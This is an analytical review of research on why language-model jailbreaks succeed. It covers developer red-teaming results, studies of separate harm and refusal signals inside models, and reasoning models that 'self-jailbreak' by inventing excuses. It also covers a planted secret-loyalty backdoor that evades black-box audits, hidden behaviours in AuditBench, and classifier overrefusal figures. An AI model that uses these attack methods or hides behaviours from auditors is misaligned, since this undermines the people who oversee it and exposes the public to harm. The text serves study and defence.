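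A developer can also narrow the gap by reducing the capability available to the user. According to *Claude Fable 5*, when that model's classifiers detect cybersecurity work, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This limits what an attacker gains, but legitimate users get the weaker model too, which can be a serious drawback when classifiers intervene often. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's classifiers intervened in 42% of cases on one benchmark before the release of Opus 5 and 5% after it, with little change in measured robustness. If those figures are right, much of the earlier blocking had added little protection.

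Luo and Han compared 15 defences and found that none was best in every situation. Well-chosen combinations of input filters, prompt changes and output filters made the models substantially safer with little loss of quality on ordinary tasks. They tested only attacks that use a single prompt, so the result may not hold for attacks that escalate gradually.

### How hard frontier models are to jailbreak

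Many older jailbreaks now fail, and finding new ones seems to take more work in the areas that developers protect most. The best evidence for this comes from the developers themselves.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) highlights Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cybersecurity attacks. The other 8.5% worked. If each attack had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's classifiers. OpenAI warns that these classifiers may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

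OpenAI also attacked Astra with its classifiers in place. One measured part of this automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, or about 23 years on a single chip. Old jailbreaks didn't work, but the search found some new ones that got help with developing software exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. The testers could see Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, so an outsider would probably have needed more effort. The figure doesn't show how much computing a single jailbreak took, and OpenAI gives no comparable figure for an earlier model.

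Four private companies also tested Astra for jailbreaks, with feedback on which safeguards had blocked their attempts, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour, and OpenAI then measured how much it reduced the model's ability to do the task. This testing is more independent than OpenAI's own, but OpenAI set the criteria and reported the results.

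SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether Astra's safeguards could separate harmful biology requests from harmless ones. The safeguards blocked 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought they should block, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. This increase in overrefusal was larger than in OpenAI's own biology test, which covered the model without its other safeguards.

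AISI is more independent of the companies, and its results for a slightly older model were less reassuring. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one that works across many requests without redesign. It obtained forbidden material for every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks that took the model many steps. AISI's contribution to OpenAI's system card for Astra covered how well people could monitor the model's reasoning, so it doesn't show whether a similar jailbreak works on Astra.

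Companies concentrate their tests and defences on biology and cybersecurity because misuse there could do the most damage. Shoplifting falls outside both fields, so Davies's ten-minute figure is probably closer than his five-hour one to the time an expert would need for a request like the shoplifting question.

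## What researchers found by opening the models

An expert who gets a model to answer the shoplifting question can't tell from the answer whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers with white-box access can examine the model's internals to find out, though almost all of this work uses open models, most of them small.

Each explanation of jailbreaks implies something different about what these researchers should find when a jailbreak works.

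| Explanation | What should happen inside the model |
|---|---|
| Competing objectives | The model registers the harm, but the drive to continue the text or obey instructions outweighs refusal |
| Mismatched generalization | The model understands the request, but either doesn't register the harm or registers it without starting to refuse |
| Change of persona | The activations move away from the usual Assistant character |
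| Unclear purpose | The model registers little harm, because the request could be innocent |

A model that detects harm and answers anyway could fit either of the first two rows, so finding a harm signal isn't enough to distinguish them. Researchers also have to find something that works against refusal.

### Directions and probes

For every token (a word or word fragment), each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, its activations. These numbers can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a "harmfulness direction", researchers average the points for many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones:

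v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They can then measure how far a new request lies along v. A probe, which serves a similar purpose, is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the activations alone.

Both methods show only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model is running and seeing whether its output changes.

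### Harm and refusal are separate signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for one direction that represents harmfulness and another that represents refusal. (This is not the Zhao group that proposed dual-objective training.) Earlier work had found a single direction associated with refusal, and many researchers assumed that it also represented harm. The team studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at two places in the prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last formatting token before the model's reply.

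Well-behaved models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so ordinary examples can't separate harm from refusal. The researchers used the models' mistakes instead. When a model answered a harmful request, its internal activations at the end of the request mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the formatting tokens that follow, they resembled those for other answered requests. When a model wrongly refused a harmless request, its activations likewise mostly resembled those for other harmless requests at first and those for other refused requests later. The models apparently represent harm first and refusal slightly later.

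Steering gave stronger evidence. The researchers asked each model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. When they pushed harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, the model began to answer "Certainly", but it generally kept answering "No" when they used the refusal direction instead. Either push could make a model refuse a harmless request in normal use, so the researchers needed the reversed answer format to tell the two effects apart.

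This result makes other studies harder to interpret. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined five models under seven kinds of attack and concluded that jailbreaks cause a model to misclassify harmful prompts as safe, because they move its activations towards those of safe prompts. But the study trained its probe on safe prompts, which models normally answer, and harmful prompts, which they normally refuse, so the probe could have learned to detect refusal instead of harm. If so, it would classify a successful jailbreak as safe because the model was about to answer. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work that measured activations at the end of the formatting tokens.

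### Which signal a jailbreak suppresses

Zhao and colleagues then looked at harmful requests that had got past refusal and checked whether the model still registered the harm. For each request they compared the activations h at the end of the request with the average for each group, over all layers:

score = similarity(h, harmful average) − similarity(h, harmless average)

A positive score means the request looks more like a harmful one. The table gives the percentage of answered harmful requests with a positive score.

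| How the request got past refusal | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string of characters | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65% | 75% |
| No jailbreak | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

On the two Llama models, strings and templates nearly always left the harm signal in place, so they must have worked by suppressing refusal. Persuasive rewordings often lowered the harm signal too. On Qwen2, however, templates lowered the harm signal more often than persuasion did. The last row shows that models can also miss harm without a jailbreak, as Llama 3 and Qwen2 did in more than 40% of the plain requests they answered.

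The percentages depend on the cutoff between harmful and harmless. Zhao and colleagues set it at zero and acknowledged that this might not be the best choice. The same score marked as harmful about a fifth of the harmless requests that Llama 3 had refused.

The competing objectives explanation predicts that a jailbreak will suppress the refusal signal but leave the harm signal intact. It is surprising to find this pattern so clearly with meaningless strings, which don't seem to give the model a new goal. This may be because attackers usually search for whichever string makes an agreeable opening most likely, so the string could indirectly produce the effect of prefix injection. These attacks would then fit competing objectives better than they appear to from outside the model.

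Persuasion has the opposite effect. If a persuasive rewording makes the request register as harmless, there is little perceived harm for another goal to outweigh. Mismatched generalization could explain this if the model never learned to recognize harm in such wording. An unclear purpose could also explain it if the rewording does make the request look more innocent. The activations don't show whether the model was misled or made a reasonable inference about the user. These rewordings also changed the request itself, whereas Meincke and colleagues mostly added social context around it, so the result may not apply to flattery or a claim of kinship.

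In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and to the models' replies. They compared successful attempts using three kinds of jailbreak.

| Jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Automated rewording (PAIR) | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
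| Disguise as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |

Role play fits competing objectives, which is how Wei and colleagues had classified it. The code disguise fits the simplest form of mismatched generalization, in which an unfamiliar format hides the harm. PAIR is harder to place because the model answered even though the refusal signal was present. A high value along the refusal direction therefore doesn't guarantee a refusal, whatever that direction measures.

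The code result also seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that models usually rated code-disguised requests as suspicious when asked to assess them. The models and prompts differed, but it may also be that a model can recognise a harmful request when asked to assess it, even if its activations don't show this when it simply receives the request. A low harm signal would then mean that the model hasn't made the judgement, though it could if asked.

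Once the model started writing, its harm signal rose in response to its own reply, even when it hadn't risen for the prompt. Chua and colleagues think this happens too late to change the answer. To test the idea, they trained models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together on harmful material, in both the prompt and the reply. Across four jailbreaks, average success fell by a factor of 4.7 on Llama and 4.8 on Qwen, with no increase in overrefusal. This is consistent with the failures being caused by a missing link between the two signals. However, the training also included ordinary examples of refusing harmful requests, which could account for some of the improvement. Those examples probably don't explain all of it, because the method balanced safety and usefulness better than six alternatives, including other kinds of safety training.

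### Components that continue and components that refuse

To fully support the competing-objectives explanation, researchers need to find the objective that works against refusal, as well as show that refusal is suppressed. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for that objective in attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

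Researchers studied Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with pairs of prompts that differed only in the position of one phrase. Each prompt contained a harmful request and a phrase inviting the model to continue. The models usually refused when the phrase was inside the user's message, but complied much more often when it came just after the message, where the model's reply would begin. The words were the same, so the difference must come from how the model treats text in its own turn.

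The researchers copied the activations of one head at a time from one version to the other and found that only a few heads mattered. They then disabled those heads individually, calling a head a safety head if the attack became more successful without it and a continuation head if the attack became less successful.

Strengthening either kind of head in Llama 2 caused a large change in the attack's success rate, in the expected direction. On one set of requests, the attack succeeded 16% of the time on the unmodified model, 4.4% with three safety heads strengthened and 64.2% with three continuation heads strengthened. On another set, the three figures were 58%, 16% and 92%.

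This is the closest internal match to competing objectives so far, because two groups of components push the same response in opposite directions. But the selection method doesn't fully support the names given to the heads. Deng and colleagues sorted heads by their effect on attack success, so a "continuation head" is by definition one that helps the attack. The name would be more convincing if the same heads also helped the model continue harmless text, and already did so before safety training. The models also wrote at most 32 tokens per reply, which left little room to begin an answer and then stop.

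The study also covers only part of the hypothesis, because its prompts mainly test competition with pretraining rather than with instruction-following. The safety heads behaved differently in the two models. Finding a conflict in the finished model doesn't show that the training objective caused it. Testing that would require training models with different objectives and checking whether the conflict changed.

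### Refusal in the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler explanation of why a model's first words matter so much. They argued that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins, so a model that gets past the opening without refusing behaves much like one without safety training.

The safety-trained version of Llama 2 7B began its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. Researchers then gave the same requests to the base version, which had been through pretraining but not safety training, and wrote the first few words of a refusal for it. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had evidently already taught both models how to continue a reply that starts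 with a refusal. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making that opening more likely.

The researchers compared the base and safety-trained models' predictions for each token of harmful answers, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. The safety-trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers supplied more tokens from the beginning of a harmful answer.

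Qi and colleagues also explained why training would produce this shortcut. People who write example responses don't write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, so the training data contains no such examples. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own replies. Once those replies reliably open with a refusal, training rarely penalises the model for continuing after a harmful opening.

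This account draws on both of Wei and colleagues' hypotheses. The tendency to continue what has begun comes from pretraining, which fits the competing objectives hypothesis. Safety training doesn't check that tendency because it lacks examples of refusing partway through an answer, a gap in coverage that fits the mismatched generalization hypothesis. That would explain why adding such examples greatly reduced the success of prewritten openings in the dual-objective experiments.

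The shortcut also seems to depend on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages. It reports that, across three models, staged training suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO between tokens 20 and 100 of a reply, and made the models more resistant to prewritten openings.

Models seem to carry a signal of harmfulness deep into a reply, which such training can build on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one more clearly as the harmful answer gets longer. The signal was strong mainly when the researchers inserted the formatting tokens that normally introduce a reply, and much weaker in the answer's own words. Chua and colleagues did find a signal in the answer's own words, averaged over the first 32 tokens, so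 it is unclear how much of the signal the model can use as it writes.

The first-tokens account explains less about unusual inputs. It explains why little stops an answer once the model has begun, but not why a request in Zulu fails to produce a refusal. It also doesn't fully explain encoded text. An encoded reply can't start with the usual refusal phrases, so if the account were sufficient, asking for an encoded reply to a plain request should work, but it rarely did on GPT-4.

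### Reasoning models that recognise harm and comply

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that reasoning before answering can go badly wrong, even though it gives a model more time to act on what it recognises. They tested open models that other developers had trained further on mathematics, code or science problems, usually without any safety examples.

The researchers tested the models on 313 plainly harmful requests, without jailbreaks. The models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before the reasoning training and 60% to 95% of the time afterwards. The judge scored harm from 1 to 5 and the researchers set the threshold at 2, so some of these answers may have been fairly mild. When asked, three of the reasoning models still classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe.

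The models often wrote an excuse for complying into their reasoning. A model might write that stealing credit card details is a crime, then assume that the user is a security professional testing a shop's defences, though nobody had suggested this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and it accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

Researchers measured one 7-billion-parameter model's activations before and after 102 of these excuses. On average, an excuse raised the model's score on a compliance direction by 3.1 and lowered its score on a perceived-harm direction by 2.9. As a control, they returned to the point before the excuse and had the model write a sentence that made no excuse. The compliance score then changed by only −0.2 and the perceived-harm score by 0.1. Because the preceding text was identical, the excuse itself must have caused the shift.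 Steering the model back towards perceived harm restored many refusals.

This resembles mismatched generalization in that the developer added long reasoning without extending safety training to cover it. It isn't a clear case of competing objectives, because the prompt doesn't set refusal against another training objective. Adding just 50 examples of reasoning about safety raised the refusal rate above 95% without hurting performance on maths and science, which also fits mismatched generalization. But the repaired model still made excuses in about 37% of the cases where it answered safely, so the examples had made it less compliant overall rather than removing the bad reasoning.

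In many of these experiments, the model recognized the harm, at least at some point, but the step from recognition to refusal did not carry over to the unfamiliar input. The usual statement of mismatched generalization therefore needs revising, because it suggests that the model fails to recognize the harm. Aziz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about low-resource languages. The code disguise is the best example of the original version, because recognition does seem to fail there.

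White-box work has not tested the part of the hypothesis about training data. A low harm signal on a disguised request doesn't show that safety training left out such requests. Deng and colleagues describe ASGuard, a method that identifies attention heads involved in tense-based jailbreaks, but identifying those heads doesn't show how the weakness arose.

### One flaw or many?

If all jailbreaks exploited the same internal weakness, a probe that predicts success for some attacks should also work on others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 10,800 attempts based on 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on five open models to predict an attempt's success from the prompt's activations.

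The probes' accuracy on attack methods included in their training data was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then trained probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving out a different one each time. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The researchers concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt.

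That counts against any account with one cause, but the result could have a less interesting explanation. Because the methods had very different success rates, a probe could do well just by detecting which method a prompt used and applying that method's success rate. It would then fail on a new method even if all the methods exploited the same weakness. Probes transferred better only on a Mistral model that the researchers describe as having no safety fine-tuning. Safety training may therefore create some of the differences between methods by blocking attacks unevenly, though one model is weak evidence.

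Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, approached the question from the opposite side and asked why one jailbreak works on several models. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times each on 20 open models with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. To measure how similarly two models represent text, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model's activations. The similarity of the models is

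shared neighbour pairs / all neighbour pairs found in either model

If two models agree on 60 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, for example, the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43.

When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good guide to whether it would work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, but similarity and shared weaknesses were more closely linked among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

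The researchers then made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. In one case this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours to 59. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then transferred better to the model it had imitated. Angell and colleagues therefore argue that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not merely a failure of safety training to generalize.

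The experiment makes a causal link plausible, though imitation also changes a model's style and its general readiness to comply. The conclusion about generalization is harder to draw, because how far refusal spreads from its training examples depends on which inputs a model represents as similar. Two models with similar representations and similar safety data should therefore fail on the same inputs, as mismatched generalization predicts. Shared representations may explain why refusal generalizes badly in the same places, which would make the two accounts compatible. They might also provide the measure of distance that the hypothesis lacks.

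### Similar refusals, different robustness

Optimised strings of characters transfer much less reliably. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested such strings on 13 open models and found that they often failed to transfer even between two sizes of Llama 2. Their more important result concerns how developers trained the models.

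The researchers had trained some of the models on preferences between responses, through RLHF or DPO, and others only to imitate good responses, including refusals. Several of the models trained by imitation looked almost as safe on ordinary harmful requests. One of them, trained on replies from the chat version of Llama 2 7B, gave fewer harmful answers on average than one of the preference-trained models.

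The models differed when the researchers used their weights to search for strings that would make them answer harmful requests. After 100 steps, the strings had not raised the rate of harmful answers from the chat version of Llama 2 7B or the preference-trained Starling model, but they had raised it by at least 40 percentage points for most of the imitators. The model trained on Llama 2's replies had learned to refuse like Llama 2 but was not as robust, although both started from the same base model.

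It is not clear that preference training caused this difference, because developers had also put several of the preference-trained models through extensive testing by human attackers. In the one comparison that kept the base model and the data the same, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with DPO was as easy to break as one trained by imitation. Meade and colleagues suspect that the model was too small or had too little data for DPO to work well. They have shown that something in training made a large difference to robustness, but not which part of training it was. An outsider who compared only the models' refusal rates on plain requests would have had no reason to expect that difference.

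The same caution applies to generalizing from these open models to the ones companies deploy. Most of the detailed work on activations used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, several of them released in 2023 or 2024. Chua and colleagues extended their method to models with 70 and 72 billion parameters and found separate harm and refusal directions in five model families, so the separation is probably not specific to one design. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were distinct in some layers and nearly merged in others. Training can also change the relationship between them, as the *HARC* experiments did deliberately. A company that has trained a model against millions of attacks may have unintentionally changed that relationship in much the same way.

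## What black-box access can and cannot settle

Most outside researchers can't check whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 has separate harm and refusal signals like those in small open models. They have to work from the models' responses, but competing objectives and mismatched generalization are claims about training. Inferring the training from the responses can fail even with a great many responses.

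### Different training, same responses

The argument for this has three premises:

1. Someone with black-box access sees only a model's responses to a finite set of prompts.
2. Two different training histories can produce models that respond to those prompts in the same way.
3. Responses that are equally likely under both histories are no evidence for one over the other.

It follows that responses alone may not identify why a model failed to refuse. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The usual rule for updating on evidence makes it more precise. If A and B are two possible training histories, then

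odds of A over B after testing = odds before testing × P(responses | A) / P(responses | B)

When both histories predict the same responses, the fraction is 1 and testing does not change the odds. Any reason the researcher already had for favouring A still counts. Mismatched generalization is therefore a more convincing explanation for encoded text than for the past tense, because with encoded text the odds favoured a gap before anyone ran the test.

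Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved a formal version for a related question, which is whether good behaviour in tests shows that a model is aligned with its developers' aims. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under a set of tests if

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D)

for every set of results D that the tests could produce. The proof assumes that a model can react to signs that someone is testing it, and so behave well in every test and differently elsewhere. The argument about jailbreaks doesn't need that assumption. It only needs two training histories that happen to lead to the same responses.

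In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a rather extreme example of models that look alike from outside. They trained three sizes of an open Qwen model to encourage violence or sabotage that would help a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views in favour of that politician. The models did this in about 70% of such conversations and almost never in similar ones about other politicians. In ordinary conversations, they behaved almost exactly as they had before this training.

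Five kinds of black-box test, each with ten prompts, failed to expose the behaviour, even when the testers knew which views triggered it. When they knew who the politician was, the most successful test exposed it in only 17% of responses. But a language model that read samples of the training data could pick out planted examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when the share was higher. Developers don't plant ordinary jailbreaks on purpose, so this shows what is possible rather than what is typical.

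Seeing the training data wouldn't settle everything either. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the same data can produce many different models, depending on the learning algorithm, the starting weights and other choices. If a refusal dataset contained hardly any past-tense requests, a gap in coverage would become a more plausible explanation, but someone would still have to train models with and without such requests to show that the gap mattered.

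### Two readings of the tense effect

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested two reasons why past-tense rewordings worked better than future-tense ones. The refusal examples may have included harmful requests about future or hypothetical events more often than about past ones, or the model may have learned to treat questions about the past as more benign.

The two readings predict almost the same responses. Under both, past-tense requests should succeed more often than future-tense ones, and training the model to refuse past-tense requests should stop them from succeeding. Asking the model to rate how harmful a past-tense request is doesn't help much in telling the readings apart. A low rating could reflect a judgement that history is harmless, but a model trained without harmful requests about the past might also give one.

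These explanations may be compatible, because a learned judgement has to come from training, and lopsided refusal examples are one possible source. Another is pretraining text, in which accounts of past crimes are mostly history and journalism. If the refusal examples were the source, the developer left something out, but if pretraining was, the model may have picked up a distinction that the developer partly wants.

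An outsider could learn more than by comparing tenses if they kept every question in the past tense and varied how long ago the events happened. If the model treats history as harmless, it should refuse questions about last month more often than questions about the nineteenth century. If only the grammar of the refusal examples matters, the date should make little difference. A researcher who began with even odds, and thought a clear effect of date was four times as likely under the first explanation as under the second, would move to 4 to 1 in favor of the first after finding one. This wouldn't settle the matter, because the refusal examples might also have mentioned recent years more often than distant ones.

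Some of the examples Andriushchenko and Flammarion used to guide the rewording were about recent years, and the attack still worked. This is weak evidence against the idea that models answer harmful requests because they are framed as questions about history, since the experiment didn't compare periods.

Wei and colleagues wrote that they were "limited to indirect confirmation" of both their hypotheses, and they called for open replications of safety-trained models that researchers could study in detail.

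### Filters, updates and hidden reasoning

So far the argument has assumed that all the responses come from one known model. With a deployed chatbot, even this may be false.

In the tense experiment, the filters in front of OpenAI's o1 models blocked on average 78% of direct requests and 27% of past-tense ones. This difference could produce a large gap in success rates even if the model itself ignored tense. If such a model answered 10% of the harmful requests that reached it, a single direct attempt would succeed 2.2% of the time (22% × 10%) and a single past-tense attempt 7.3% of the time (73% × 10%). At least one of 20 independent past-tense attempts would succeed 78% of the time. The published rates for o1-preview were 2% for direct requests and 78% for up to 20 past-tense attempts.

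The 10% figure was chosen to fit the results, and real attempts aren't independent, so this is no reason to think that o1-preview ignored tense. But its headline rates are compatible with refusals that don't depend on tense. The GPT-4o result is much harder to explain this way, because the first past-tense attempt already succeeded on 57% of requests and Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported no such filter on that model.

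Researchers can reduce this problem when the company's interface explicitly reports blocks. Jordan, for example, logged them separately from the models' own refusals. The problem is harder to reduce when a company passes sensitive requests to a different model, as Anthropic does with some requests to Claude Fable 5, because a researcher who overlooks the switch will attribute one model's answer to another.

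Companies also change models without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 APIs from ten providers over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes on 29 APIs. There was no independent record to compare them with, but one provider, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. Thirty-four of the suspected changes were to models with public weights, so choosing an open model doesn't guarantee stability if somebody else runs it.

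Those checks relied on token probabilities. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), only a fraction of public interfaces provide them, and earlier methods that use text alone need too many queries for continuous monitoring. The paper offers a cheaper text-only method, tried on 131 interfaces. It also lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the standing instructions of xAI's Grok chatbot. A researcher who tested direct requests before such a change and jailbreaks after it could easily mistake the effect of the change for an effect of the jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues reduced this risk by collecting each model's data within six days. Mixing direct requests and jailbreaks during collection would also help, because any change would then affect both.

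Ten responses to repeated queries can also contain less information than ten independent responses, because the model may repeat an answer. At its default settings, GPT-5.6 Sol gave identical final answers in 23.3% of the pairs that Jordan compared within the same condition.

Reasoning models add a further difficulty because outsiders may not see their full reasoning. For o1, OpenAI showed users only a summary. A summary could mention possible harm but leave out the step that determined the model's answer, and outsiders have no way to check.

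### What a controlled experiment can recover

Outsiders can still find out which features of a conversation change a model's response, despite these problems. For example, in August 2026 Jordan's study tested nine production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone refuses a large request before hearing a smaller one.

The smaller question in each of the 60 items asked for one negative opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has long known about. The larger version asked the model to rank every agency, call the ranking objectively correct, and insult anyone who disagreed. Jordan kept only items whose smaller question Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts, then took new measurements of how often each model complied when asked directly.

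The smaller question came last in every conversation, and its wording never changed. There were four conditions, each run ten times per item on every model:

- The model received the question directly.
- The model first answered a harmless question on the same topic.
- The model first received the larger version, which it was expected to refuse.
- The model first received a large request on an unrelated topic, which it was also expected to refuse.

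Two judge models from other companies labelled each answer without being shown the condition or which model had written it. An answer counted as compliance only if both judges labelled it that way. Where the judges agreed, their labels matched a human reader's on 81 of 89 sample answers.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request | Change from direct, in points |
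|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

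The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be chance, but the other seven are statistically significant.

Every model complied less often after the harmless opening question than when asked directly. Haiku 4.5's compliance rate was 16 points lower after the larger request than when asked directly, but 13.5 points higher than after the harmless question. A researcher who used only the harmless question as a baseline would have drawn the wrong conclusion about five of the nine models.

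The unrelated request measures how much of the effect comes from having refused anything at all. It raised compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5, a little under half of the full effect, and lowered it significantly on five other models. (For Haiku 4.5, Jordan reports a fall of 30.5 points, which is more than the direct rate in the table, so the baseline must have differed or one of the figures is wrong.) The related request led to more compliance than the unrelated one on all nine models, so retreating from a larger version of the same question seems to raise compliance in general, and the models differ mainly in how they react to having just refused.

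This also shows that further black-box tests can reduce underdetermination. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered direct questions at similar rates, so direct questions alone gave little reason to think they worked differently. But the effect of adding an earlier refusal on compliance differed between the two models by almost 60 points. Any explanation that treats them alike has to account for that difference.

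The effect didn't carry over to requests from public test sets that the models had refused, where Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. Most of those requests asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, rather than an opinion. To test whether this mattered, Jordan compared 265 requests for usable content with model-written versions that asked for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests in all four attempts.

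This is a large effect, but the models had refused the original requests only some of the time, so it doesn't amount to removing 263 firm refusals. Jordan calculated that about 29 of the 265 would have passed all four attempts even if rewriting had changed nothing. The rewriting changed both the wording and what the user would receive, and no control changed only the wording. An answer to a rewritten request also isn't a jailbreak in Wei and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't give the user what the original request asked for.

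The study is strong evidence that the earlier exchange changed how these models answered these questions, but much weaker evidence about why. Jordan proposes that a model tries to stay consistent with its own refusal, but acknowledges inferring this from behaviour alone. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its refusals of the larger request with an offer to do something else, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5. When such an offer already covered the smaller question, the model was more likely to answer it, but this association disappeared once Jordan controlled for the type of request and whether the model had really refused the larger one.

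Jordan proposes inserting the same refusal into conversations with and without an offer of alternatives. Anyone who can edit the conversation history through an API could run this test. It would show whether the offer changes the answer, but not what in Anthropic's training makes Opus 5 offer alternatives so often. Eight of the nine models were available only under names that the companies can reassign to new versions at any time, so a later test might give different results.

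### How much access an audit needs

Auditors who have to judge whether a model is safe face similar limits. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue against relying on queries in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out without further assumptions, and the results depend heavily on which inputs the auditors think to try. A developer who knows the tests can fix those cases without fixing the underlying problem. Auditors can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. They also can't rely on a model's explanations of its decisions, which tend not to match its actual reasoning.

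With white-box access, auditors can use the model's gradients to search for attacks, look for particular information in its activations, and fine-tune it to reveal hidden abilities. For example, sample conversations can show that a model panders to its users' politics, but they can't show that it never does. If no classifier could recover a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander. Access to the training data and documentation would let auditors trace a failure to a particular dataset or decision, which is what both of Wei and colleagues' hypotheses require.

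Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks are competitive with white-box attacks, particularly on language models. Their argument for white-box access is therefore stronger for diagnosing failures than for finding them.

Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have, mainly because queries provide evidence about the system people will use, whereas the same data or training method could have produced many different systems. Black-box tests are also relatively cheap, and auditors can reuse them when the developer changes the model's design. But Cen and Alur agree that such tests aren't always sufficient and, in particular, can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. They disagree with Casper and colleagues mostly about how much more access to ask for, since Cen and Alur think full access to the training process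 is often unnecessary.

A later experiment suggests that access to a model's internals does not always help. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each version and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right 35.5% of the time. The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools helped with some versions but did worse overall than the best black-box tool. One white-box tool, which steered the model towards honesty, reduced success to 22.3%.

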